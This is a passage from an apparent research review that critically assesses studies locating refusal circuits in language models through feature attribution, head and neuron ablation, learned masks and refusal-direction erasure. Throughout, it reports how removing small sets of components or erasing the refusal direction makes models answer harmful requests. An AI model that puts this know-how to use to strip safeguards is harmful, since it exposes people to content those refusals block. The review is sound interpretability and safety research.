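A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the retrained model, since the small circuit would then describe the model people use. But the constraint applies to the average loss on ordinary text, where harmful requests are rare, so the model's refusals could change a lot without affecting that average much. The developer would have to test them again.

### What learned features leave out

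Heads and MLP layers divide up the residual stream exactly, but sparse-autoencoder features only approximate it. If x is an activation vector, f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, and d₁, d₂ and so on are their directions, then, leaving aside a constant,

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

where ε is the error, the part of x that the features miss. Researchers often keep ε as an extra node in the circuit so that the rest of the model still receives its normal input. Arora and colleagues allowed this in their comparison when an error's attribution score was high enough. An error node counts as one unit but is an entire vector with no interpretation, so a feature circuit can be small and faithful while an unexplained node does much of the work.

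Using parts of the model's weights as the unit has a similar problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that mattered at each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a safety-related example, which the company presents as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Weakening a single feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the loss. That feature is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

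Described in features, this is about as compact as a behaviour can be. But the refusal feature only acts on the result of an earlier computation that recognises harm, and that computation was harder to identify. Weakening a harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't consistently restore accuracy. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over many layers. It also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways it hasn't fully characterised.

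### Scores for attribution graphs

An attribution graph, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features usually come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using sparse features. Error nodes hold whatever it fails to reproduce. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them:

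- The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens through features alone.
- The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from an error node. That feature gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7:

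(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / 1.7 = 74%

The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for every node that features mostly explain, even if the path further back passes through an error node. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score above 80% for the transcoders they trained on the original and the retrained GPT-2.

Graph completeness measures how well the features in a graph cover the computation on one prompt, which is different from the completeness of a circuit. The graph may contain hundreds of features, so a high score doesn't mean that a short list of them would reproduce the behaviour.

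Both scores also rely on gradients rather than ablations, with attention patterns and other nonlinear steps held fixed. The graph therefore leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns. Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output.

Features that are inactive on the prompt don't appear in the graph, so neither score can account for a dormant backup. Even if a graph for a refusal scored 100% on both measures, the model might still refuse after researchers ablated every feature in the graph.

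## How much of refusal the top-ranked heads and neurons explain

Published estimates of how many components a model needs to refuse range from a single attention head to thousands of neurons. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. But the researchers also used different methods to choose components and change their outputs, and they measured different outcomes.

### Claims that a few parts carry safety

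Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the most concentrated effect, in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. For each harmful request, they ablated the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and scored each head by how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They then ablated the top-scoring head for that request and generated an answer. Over three sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, it rose from 27% to 55%.

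The result is less striking than it sounds because the top-scoring head could differ from request to request. If ablating each head ended refusal on a random 0.1% of requests, about 64% of requests would have at least one head, among the model's 1,024, whose ablation ended refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhou and colleagues also scored heads over a whole set of requests, and ablating the single top head then raised the share of harmful answers to 72%.

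The type of ablation raises a more serious doubt. The researchers either made the head attend equally to every token so far or shrank its output almost to zero. The first method consistently weakened safety more, and they report that shrinking a head's output doesn't significantly change the model's answers. If the model needed the head's normal output, removing it should have done similar damage. Some of the 64% therefore probably comes from the unusual output a head produces when it attends to every token equally. The result shows that changing one head can disrupt refusal, but not that the head normally supplies much of it.

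To find "safety neurons", Chen, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how differently they activate in a model before and after safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that this work found as few as 5% of neurons have over 90% of the causal effect on safety. It also cites a finding that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models.

In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 5% of the neurons would be about 23,000. If those neurons shared 90% of the effect equally, each would supply about 0.004% of it. Such a result narrows down where to look, but refusal could still be very diffuse.

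### A largely negative search in Gemma 2B

In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan found no small circuit that explained refusal in general. The main experiments used three pairs of requests that differed by one word, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business. Tan scored each response by taking the logit of "I", which opens many of Gemma's refusals, and subtracting the average of all other logits. The score was about 25 on the harmful requests and 18 on the harmless ones.

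Replacing the output of any single attention or MLP layer with its output on the harmless request hardly changed this score. Tan then replaced groups of six layers at a time, testing attention and MLP layers separately at two token positions. Four of the twelve combinations moved the score at least halfway to its harmless level:

- early MLP layers, at the harmful word
- middle attention layers, at the last token
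- middle MLP layers, at the last token
- late MLP layers, at the last token.

Of the 48 heads in the middle layers, Tan picked the eight that attend most directly from the last token to the harmful word. Replacing the outputs of all eight moved the score 90% of the way to its harmless level. Inserting their outputs from a harmful request into the harmless run moved the score 70% of the way toward its harmful level, although the model refused only one of the three harmless requests. When Tan also inserted the outputs of five heads that attend to the previous token, most of the effect disappeared, so those heads seem to counteract the first eight.

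This apparent compact circuit didn't generalise to a larger and more varied set of requests, where replacing the eight heads' outputs still shifted the logit score but didn't lower the refusal rate. Tan suspects that the heads matter mainly when the harmful word comes at the end of the request, as it does in all three pairs.

The model may also have more refusal signal than it needs. Tan measured the strength of the refusal direction at about 11 on harmful requests and 4 on harmless ones, and clear refusals appeared from about 6 upwards, so an intervention has to remove about 70% of the difference before the refusals stop. A smaller reduction would change the logit score but not the refusal rate.

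The logit score rose steadily with the strength of the direction, so this surplus doesn't explain why single layers barely affected the score. Tan suggests that many components each contribute a little and that self-repair hides part of their effect. To support the claim of self-repair, Tan erased the direction at layer 5 and found that it later recovered almost to its normal strength. But the model writes most of the direction between layers 3 and 12, so later layers would have added much of it anyway. The experiment doesn't show how much extra they added in response to the erasure.

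Tan called the project a largely negative result and doubted that the model has a crisp refusal circuit. The main experiments used only three pairs of requests, so they provide weak evidence for or against such a circuit.

### An important head that ranks 292nd

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, offers a reason why some rankings fail. Frank looked for heads that link a model's recognition of a sensitive topic to its decision to refuse. The prompts for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, were questions about politically sensitive subjects in China, each paired with a similar question about another country. One head in layer 17 ranked 149th by its direct contribution to the output on 24 pairs of questions and 292nd on 120 pairs, so a list of the top 20 by that measure would have left it out.

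Frank found the layer-17 head with two other tests. The first changed each candidate head's output along a direction that separates sensitive from ordinary questions, and the layer-17 head came sixth. Frank then ran activation patching in both directions on the ten heads that did best in the first test, and the layer-17 head had the strongest combined result. Patching it into the run on the sensitive question closed 1.13% of the gap between the two questions, and patching it the other way reproduced 0.34% of the gap. These effects are small but unlikely to be noise, because no combined result was as large when Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times.

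Frank calls this head a gate because it seems to act by triggering later heads that strengthen the signal. Ablating it reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested and increased the sixth's. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, ablating the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, while ablating random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9%. Ranking heads by direct contribution picks out those that write the answer and misses a head that acts through them.

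This doesn't make the gate a large part of the explanation. Frank patched only ten heads, of which the gate was the strongest, and the other 1,142 heads might include stronger ones. MLP layers also supplied about 23% of the direct contribution on these questions, and about 61% when the prompts focused on a single topic.

It is also unclear how much the Qwen result concerns refusal. By an automated count, the model refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions. The patching test measured how likely the model was to give the answer it had given to the paired question. Even a model that censored nothing would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, so part of the gap must come from the difference in subject.

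The tests on two smaller models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, used harmful requests. The leading head in Phi-4-mini closed 3.4% of the gap in one direction and reproduced 3.3% in the other. The leading head in Gemma-2-2B closed 8.4% and reproduced 1.3%. Ablating these heads weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

### Counting refusals in Phi and Gemma

Frank then tested whether intervening on heads changes the answers a model writes. Phi-4-mini answered 120 harmful requests in six conditions, and annotators who didn't know the conditions labelled 33 answers from each. The two main annotators agreed on 194 of the 198 answers.

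| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini (of 768) | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The leading head | 32 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Top ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier, mixed set of 26 heads | 14 |

Ten heads, or 1.3% of the total, were enough to end most refusals, but neither the top-ranked head alone nor a group of heads within one layer had a clear effect. The results for the smaller groups are imprecise because there were so few answers. The 95% interval for the top-ranked head runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8.

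The sharp drop in refusals after removing ten heads could mean that heads in different layers compensate for each other, or only that removing ten uses up the model's surplus of refusal signal. Refusal counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 26 heads had a smaller effect than the ten, although 33 answers per condition are too few to rule out chance. A larger set can have a smaller effect if it includes heads that oppose refusal, and Frank found two groups of heads with opposing effects. The contributions of the two groups' leading heads had a correlation of −0.86 across prompts.

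None of the six conditions changed ten random heads, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from general damage to the model. The annotators also labelled only whether the model refused, so an answer garbled by an intervention would presumably count as a non-refusal.

In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on several groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, by an automated count. Yet Gemma's leading head had the largest patching effect of the three models in one direction. A head can clearly influence the internal signal without controlling whether the model refuses.

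Frank also compared an internal measure with the human labels for Phi. Across all interventions, larger changes in the measure were associated with fewer refusals (correlation 0.43). Within each type of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, which is compatible with no relationship. The measure mostly reflected which intervention the model had received, so it can't replace reading the answers.

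The same caution applies to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ablating ten top-ranked heads weakened a signal specific to refusals for lack of knowledge far more than ablating random heads did. But the test measured this signal inside the model, not how often the model refused.

### Smaller effects in larger models

Frank used the same procedure to compare a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The table shows the effect of the strongest head in the direction test and the share of the gap closed by the best head in the patching test, which is often a different head.

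| Models | Strongest head in the direction test (nats per token) | Gap closed by the best patched head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 8.4% and 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 and 0.083 | 3.4% and 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 2.4% and 1.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 1.1% and 3.2% |

In all four families, the strongest head had a smaller effect in the larger model, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. The patching results mostly agree, but in Qwen3 the share of the gap nearly tripled. Two Llama models also go against the trend, though Frank didn't count them as a pair because they belong to different generations. The strongest head had an effect of 0.039 in the 3B model and 0.382 in the 70B model.

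The direction test reversed each head's signal and made it four times as strong, rather than just erasing it, so the nats in the table don't measure the heads' normal contributions. A weaker top head also doesn't show that refusal is spread over more heads, because MLP layers might contribute more to refusal in larger models, or other heads might compensate better. Measuring the spread would require a cumulative curve for each model, on prompts that the researchers didn't use to rank the heads.

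Choosing the head is also difficult. In a 3B Llama model, the selected head changed when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. In the 70B model, two screening methods led to different heads, which closed 1.3% and 2.0% of the gap.

### Small sets found by learned masks

A ranking scores each component separately, whereas an optimiser can learn a mask that selects the whole set together, keeping as few components as it can while still producing the desired outcome. Researchers using learned masks report much smaller sets with much larger effects.

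In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried masks over attention heads, over neurons and over both, then removed the selected components and measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. They count each individual output of the model's weight matrices as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. The last column shows results on a test set from a different source than the requests used to train the masks.

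| Components removed | Harmful answers | Harmful answers on the other test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% |

On the other test set, removing under 1% of the neurons and no heads was at least as effective as removing both neurons and heads. The head-only mask was the least effective, although it removed about 91 of the model's 1,024 heads. It also damaged general knowledge the most, lowering accuracy on a broad set of exam questions by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for each of the other two masks. A researcher who considers only heads could therefore conclude that refusal is more diffuse than it would appear if neurons were also considered.

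*SafeSeek* also reports a circuit that is sufficient for safety on its own. It consists of 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, whereas the set whose removal caused the collapse consists of 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons. So the evidence for necessity and the evidence for sufficiency come from different circuits.

The sufficient circuit gave no harmful answers, but a model can do that without refusing. Elsewhere in the paper, a mask trained with a simpler method also brought the rate of unwanted answers to zero, but only because the model had stopped working, and its accuracy on school maths problems was also zero.

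In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted refusals directly in three models that had been pretrained but not safety-trained, and that refused only some harmful requests. They trained masks to select rows of the MLP weight matrices and left attention running as normal. Each mask was trained so that the model would refuse when it used only the selected MLP rows and comply when it used only the remaining ones.

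| Model | Whole model refuses | Selected rows alone | Without the selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 0% |

Each circuit contained 0.74% to 0.80% of the rows. The test requests came from a different dataset than the training requests. On another dataset, removing the circuits raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing random sets of rows of the same size had a much smaller effect.

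These are strong results for interventions, but the circuits don't accurately reproduce the models' behaviour. If the floor is a refusal rate of zero, N is 100% for all three models, while F is 208% for Llama, 285% for Qwen and 640% for Mistral. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score 100% in the middle column.

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast for a related behaviour in Llama-2-7b-chat. A learned mask with under 10% of the connections reproduced the behaviour, but a similar number of top-ranked connections did not.

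### Why a mask can succeed where a ranking fails

If contributions added up and a ranking measured them exactly, the ranking's top 50 would be the components with the largest positive contributions, and no mask of 50 components could raise the refusal log-odds more. When a mask does much better with the same number of components, either the ranking's scores are wrong or the components interact.

Scores are often wrong, as with the low rank of Frank's gate head. A mask avoids this problem because the optimiser evaluates the whole set by the final outcome.

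A mask also has the advantage of accounting for interactions between components. A mask trained to stop refusal has to include both inputs to an OR gate, and one trained to preserve refusal has to keep both inputs to an AND gate. *SafeEvo* trains for both outcomes at once, so in principle it covers both cases.

The optimiser can also succeed in a way that reveals little about the original model. Switching off over 99% of the MLP rows puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and the optimiser may select rows only because they produce refusals in that state. Llama-3-8B has about a million MLP rows, and specifying which 0.74% to keep takes about 66,000 bits. The mask is therefore a substantial set of trained parameters, even though the model's weights never change.

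The Mistral result fits this explanation. The whole model refused 16% of requests, while the selected rows refused 100%. The rows might contain a real refusal mechanism that the rest of the model usually suppresses. But training the mask on refusals might also have assembled a refusing network out of parts that do something else in normal use. Either possibility could produce these refusal rates, so the rates can't distinguish between them.

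Repeated training runs didn't produce the same circuit either. Circuits from independent runs on the same model overlapped by only 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their rows. Two random sets of this size would share under 1%. Yu and colleagues take the result as evidence that models implement refusal redundantly. Like the earlier finding that largely different sets of weight rows can install refusal, this result is ambiguous, because the runs may have found several existing mechanisms or several ways to build one.

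A further experiment in *SafeEvo* shows how flexible the choice of rows can be. The researchers gave the models safety training but allowed it to change only certain rows. Training the circuit's rows worked best, but training the same number of random rows also worked fairly well:

| Model | Harmful answers before training | After training random rows | After training the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
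| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Random rows gave between 62% and 79% of the circuit's improvement. The circuit's advantage suggests that its rows have some connection to refusal, but an optimiser could also produce a lot of refusal from random rows, at least when it could change their weights.

Random sets are too weak a control for a learned mask, because nobody has optimised them for anything. A better control would be a mask of the same size trained for an arbitrary outcome, such as answering every request with a remark about the weather. If that mask also reached 100% with under 1% of the rows, the small size of the refusal circuit would be little evidence of how the model refuses. The refusal circuit should also answer harmless requests, and its refusal log-odds should correlate with the full model's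 across requests.

### Differences between training methods

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the way developers train a model to refuse affects which components matter. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the model imitates good answers.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning: the answers include the reasons why a request is safe or harmful.
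- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation): the model learns to prefer a good answer over a bad one.

They patched whole layers first, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then patched MLP layers and the five heads with the highest attribution scores. A positive effect means that a component supports refusal, and a negative effect means that it opposes refusal.

In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from one head that opposed refusal (−0.33). The same head's effect was −0.20 after reasoning-augmented training and −0.15 after ORPO. The last MLP layer dominated after reasoning-augmented training (+0.90), while the effects after ORPO were spread over several MLP layers.

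In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. After reasoning-augmented training, one MLP layer opposed refusal (−0.44), another supported it (+0.25), and the heads hardly mattered. The same training method therefore produced concentrated effects in one model family and even effects in another.

These figures describe the spread among a handful of preselected components, not the whole model. The 0.90 in Llama belongs to an entire MLP layer with 14,336 neurons, so the computation could still be spread widely within it. If the Gemma effects are shares of the total, any five of them add up to at least 120%, so they can't be separate contributions. In that case, the even pattern may come from components that depend on or duplicate each other.

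The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Supervised fine-tuning and reasoning-augmented training used 20,000 prompts, but ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so the researchers used a different set of 11,179 for it. The models also differed in how well they refused. On one set of harmful requests, many of them disguised or reworded, the Llama models gave harmful answers 34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after reasoning-augmented training and 1% after ORPO. Some of the differences between their components may therefore reflect how strongly each model refuses rather than how it refuses.

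Evenly spread effects didn't guarantee safety in Gemma. Components had similar effects after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but the supervised fine-tuned model answered 31% of those requests harmfully, while the ORPO model answered none harmfully.

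## Circuits that write and read the refusal direction

Erasing the refusal direction stops refusal far more reliably than ablating a ranked list of heads, so some researchers now use the direction to split the search for a circuit in two. They pick a layer where the direction has a strong effect, then search separately for the earlier components that write to the direction and the later components that turn it into the words of a refusal.

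The dot product of the residual stream with the refusal direction at that layer is a single number, called the coordinate z. It is a simpler target for each search than refusal as a whole. Researchers can score the earlier components by how well they reproduce z, and the later ones by how well they carry a change in z through to the answer.

The split explains refusal only to the extent that refusal passes through z. To measure this, researchers can ablate the earlier circuit, set z back to its normal value and leave the rest of the stream as the ablation left it. If m is the refusal log-odds, the share of the loss that comes back is

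(m(z restored) − m(ablated)) / (m(clean) − m(ablated))

Suppose the log-odds fall from 5 to −4, then rise to 3.2 when z is restored to its normal value. The share of the loss recovered is 7.2/9, or 80%, and the other 20% must involve other directions in the stream.

### The layers that write the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the components that write the refusal direction in four open chat models, treating each attention or MLP layer as one component. In each model, they chose the layer where erasing the direction produced the highest rate of harmful answers. They then erased it from the outputs of the earlier components instead, and kept removing components from the edited set while the rate of harmful answers stayed nearly as high.

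| Model | Components in the final set | Effect of editing the set | Effect of editing only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 91% | 34.6% |

The third column compares the set with erasing the direction once, at the chosen layer. Siu and colleagues conclude that a sparse, identifiable mechanism builds the refusal direction and that refusal is not diffuse.

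The sets are called sufficient because editing them is enough to stop refusal. But the edit stops the set from writing to the direction, so the result is evidence that the set is necessary. Editing only the other components, which leaves the set to write to the direction alone, is closer to a test of faithfulness. In Qwen3-4B, this removed about a third of the refusals that the full edit removes.

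Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly than the other two models. But if the excluded components only duplicated the named set, editing them alone should change nothing. In Qwen3-4B, the rates of harmful answers after the two edits add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the requests must have received a harmful answer after each edit on its own. Refusing those requests seems to need both groups.

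### Whether a third of the components is sparse

The four sets contain 36% of the earlier components on average. Of the 45 components in them, 32 are MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons. Such a set would help a developer decide where to look, but it is far from a short list of parts with known functions.

The named components also supply only 50% to 63% of the direction. Siu and colleagues attribute the rest to the diffuse effect of components that each contributed too little to be selected but together make up the difference.

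The near-zero results for the excluded components in Gemma and Phi are compatible with this. Siu and colleagues measured the rate of harmful answers, and a model with surplus refusal signal can lose much of it and still refuse. Removing the 37% to 50% that the excluded components supply could therefore leave most refusals intact. The comparison is rough, because erasing the direction early also changes what later components write. Measuring log-odds for the same edits would show how much the excluded components contribute.

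At the start of the second round of selection, all the remaining candidates were edited together, and leaving out any one of them made almost no difference. Individual components began to matter only after many others had been removed, so their apparent importance depends partly on the order of removal. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in all four versions of each model's set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Phi-4-mini had 8 components in all four versions and 9 in only some.

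The size of the set also depends on the cut-offs, ranging from 20% to 56% of the earlier components across the settings they tried. They report that the rate of harmful answers stayed within about five percentage points, but with the loosest setting of one cut-off, it fell by 13 to 20 points in three of the four models.

The strongest evidence that the sets capture something specific to refusal comes from side effects. In Phi-4-mini, erasing the direction from every earlier component lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points on school maths problems and by 22 on general exam questions. Erasing it only from the named set, and only along its largest dimensions, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on each. The differences were much smaller in the other three models.

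The refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one, although Siu and colleagues describe it as sparse. They base this on the share of the stream's dimensions needed to hold 95% of its squared length, which is 51% to 54% for the four refusal directions. A direction whose coordinates were drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55%. As a control, they cut randomly rotated versions of the direction down to the same number of dimensions and found that these had little effect. This control is weak because a random rotation produces an essentially unrelated direction, which should fail however many dimensions it keeps.

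The contributions reported in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* are less concentrated. MLP layers write to the direction as well as the heads described earlier, and they supply 38% of the total. If attention supplies the other 62%, the ten strongest heads account for about 28% of the total.

### Leaving out the best layer

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, erasing each layer's own refusal direction from that layer led to harmful answers on 97 of 100 requests. Skipping the layer whose direction works best on its own made almost no difference. The count was then 98, and the average refusal score changed from −0.98 to −0.96.

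The result shows that the edit doesn't depend on the best layer, but it doesn't show that other layers duplicate that layer's role in refusal. The residual stream carries the signal forward, so erasing the direction at the next layer removes most of what the skipped layer left behind, provided that neighbouring layers have similar directions.

Erasing the best layer's direction at every layer also produced 97 harmful answers, but with an average score of −3.67. The two edits suppressed the refusal signal by very different amounts, which the counts of harmful answers do not show.

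Joad and colleagues had much less success in the same model. Their test set was balanced so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful requests. After they erased any one of their 11 refusal directions, it still refused between 35% and 64%. In Gemma-2-9B, three of the directions brought refusals down to zero when erased. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant paths that survive the edit. Differences in where the edits were applied could also explain the gap. Comparing the same edit at one layer and at every layer would help to separate the two explanations.

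### The connections that carry the signal to the output

To find the components that read the refusal direction, researchers change the signal at one layer and trace its effects through later layers. Adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour is called steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three small chat models to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

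They then ran the steered and unsteered models on identical text and compared them at each position where the two preferred different next tokens. Here the unsteered model is the floor, so F is the circuit's share of the change in preference between those two tokens. This comparison covers whole answers rather than only the first token.

| Model | Connections after the steered layer | Connections needed for an F of 85% |
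|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large had an F below 10%. When Cheng and colleagues let the steering signal pass only through the connections outside the circuit, F was close to zero. They take this as evidence that the circuit is complete.

The complement's near-zero score is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete than it seems, because the score stayed near zero at every circuit size tested, including sizes at which the circuit itself was far from faithful. A bottleneck where the signal leaves the steered layer could explain this. In Gemma, the signal can leave that layer through only 188 connections, and the 900-connection circuit includes about 71 of them. Blocking the most important of these 188 would stop much of the signal, whatever the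 later connections do. The low score therefore shows that the signal needs the circuit, but the circuit may still omit connections that the signal uses.

Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of obtaining a steering vector: taking the difference between average activations, training a vector to predict suitable answers, and training it to prefer one answer over another. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked well for the others.

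The circuits may overlap because the later layers contain a shared route to refusal that all three vectors activate, or because a few connections transmit almost any large change at that layer. To help distinguish these explanations, one could steer the model towards something unrelated, such as answering in French, and check how much the resulting circuit overlaps with the circuits for these vectors.

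*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides some evidence against a single shared route to refusal. It studied two groups of features in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one that produces content-safety language and one that produces more general deflection. Ablating the groups at different depths had separate effects that persisted into late layers, which favours two refusal circuits over two detectors feeding a common one. The separation was incomplete, since ablating the content-safety features at a late layer also affected prompts associated with the other group. That ablation also changed the wording from first-person refusals to third-person warnings, so late components may control how the model refuses as well as whether it does.

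### Both halves in one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran both searches in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either side of one middle layer. Their "reconstruction circuit" rebuilds z, and their "transmission circuit" carries steering to the output.

For reconstruction, the floor was a run with the refusal direction erased at every layer. A circuit of 699 of the 260,956 connections before the chosen layer had an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9%. These scores are very high for 0.27% of the connections, but they measure z summed over the prompt, not refusal itself.

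To test refusal, the researchers used a different set of connections, the 3,000 ranked highest, whether or not they formed complete paths from the input. The model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests normally and 6.3% with the refusal direction erased. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 connections kept their normal values, and 20.3% when only those connections were ablated.

Ablating them also lowered the average refusal log-odds from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of the same size left it between 4.6 and 4.7. The researchers then restored z at every prompt token and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The log-odds returned to 4.1, so restoring z alone recovered 94.2% of the drop (95% interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

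This is weaker evidence than it looks that nearly all of refusal passes through one number, because the replacement values came from a run in which the researchers had erased the refusal direction and changed nothing else directly. The damage began as a loss along that direction, so it isn't surprising that restoring it repaired most of the damage. The repair wasn't guaranteed, because erasing the direction in early layers also changes other parts of the stream in later layers, but those changes turned out to matter little.

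A harmless request would change the stream in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that change matters for refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu describe the 94.2% as specific to this ablation and this measure, and don't claim that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

For transmission, they steered the model against refusal and found a circuit of 8,000 connections, 4.1% of those after the chosen layer, with an F of 87.1% and an N of 99.7%. The effects on generated answers were just as clear:

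| Where the steering signal could travel | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Everywhere | 3.1% |
| Only through the circuit | 9.4% |
| Only through a random circuit | 98.4% |
| Everywhere except the circuit | 98.4% |
| Everywhere except a random circuit | 7.8% |

### Two stages against one

If the refusal direction is a good place to divide the computation, two short searches might find a better circuit than one long search from input to output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined the 699-connection reconstruction circuit to a second circuit for the later layers, and compared the combination with direct circuits of equal size. They found the second circuit by erasing the direction, and it is different from the transmission circuit in the steering experiment.

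| Connections | F of the two-stage circuit | F of the direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

With only the largest two-stage circuit working normally, the model refused 90.6% of harmful requests in generated text, compared with 51.6% for the direct circuit of the same size. The direct search eventually found a circuit with complete paths and a similar F (86.5%), but that circuit needed 21,605 connections.

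When the direct circuit grew from 8,699 to 10,699 connections, its F fell by three points, so the added connections must have worked against refusal on balance. A ranking by estimated importance includes such connections whenever the estimates are wrong. Shorter searches may give better estimates because less of the network lies between each connection and the target.

The way the researchers count connections may also favour the two-stage circuit. This circuit passes the complete residual stream from the first stage to the second, so one connection from that point to a later component can carry the combined output of every earlier component. A direct circuit needs a separate connection from each earlier component to do the same. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that connection counts aren't comparable across circuits with different boundaries, and that seems to apply here to some extent.

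This comparison also doesn't test z alone, because it passes the complete stream. The result supports dividing the search at this layer, but information could cross the layer in any direction.

### Sycophancy under similar tests

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu repeated the analysis for sycophancy, using pairs of instructions that told the model to flatter the user or not to. They used one direction computed at the end of the prompt and another averaged over the answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100.

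A small share of the connections again carried almost all of the steering effect. Steering along the answer direction lowered the average score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score was 39.4 when the signal could travel only through 2,998 connections, or 4.3% of those available, and 80.0 when it could travel only through the rest.

Finding the connections that write the directions was much harder:

| Target and source of the replacement values | Connections | F | N |
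|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal coordinate, direction erased | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Prompt sycophancy coordinate, coordinate replaced | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Answer sycophancy coordinate, coordinate replaced | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy coordinate, whole instruction changed | 200,000 | 82.9% | 100.0% |

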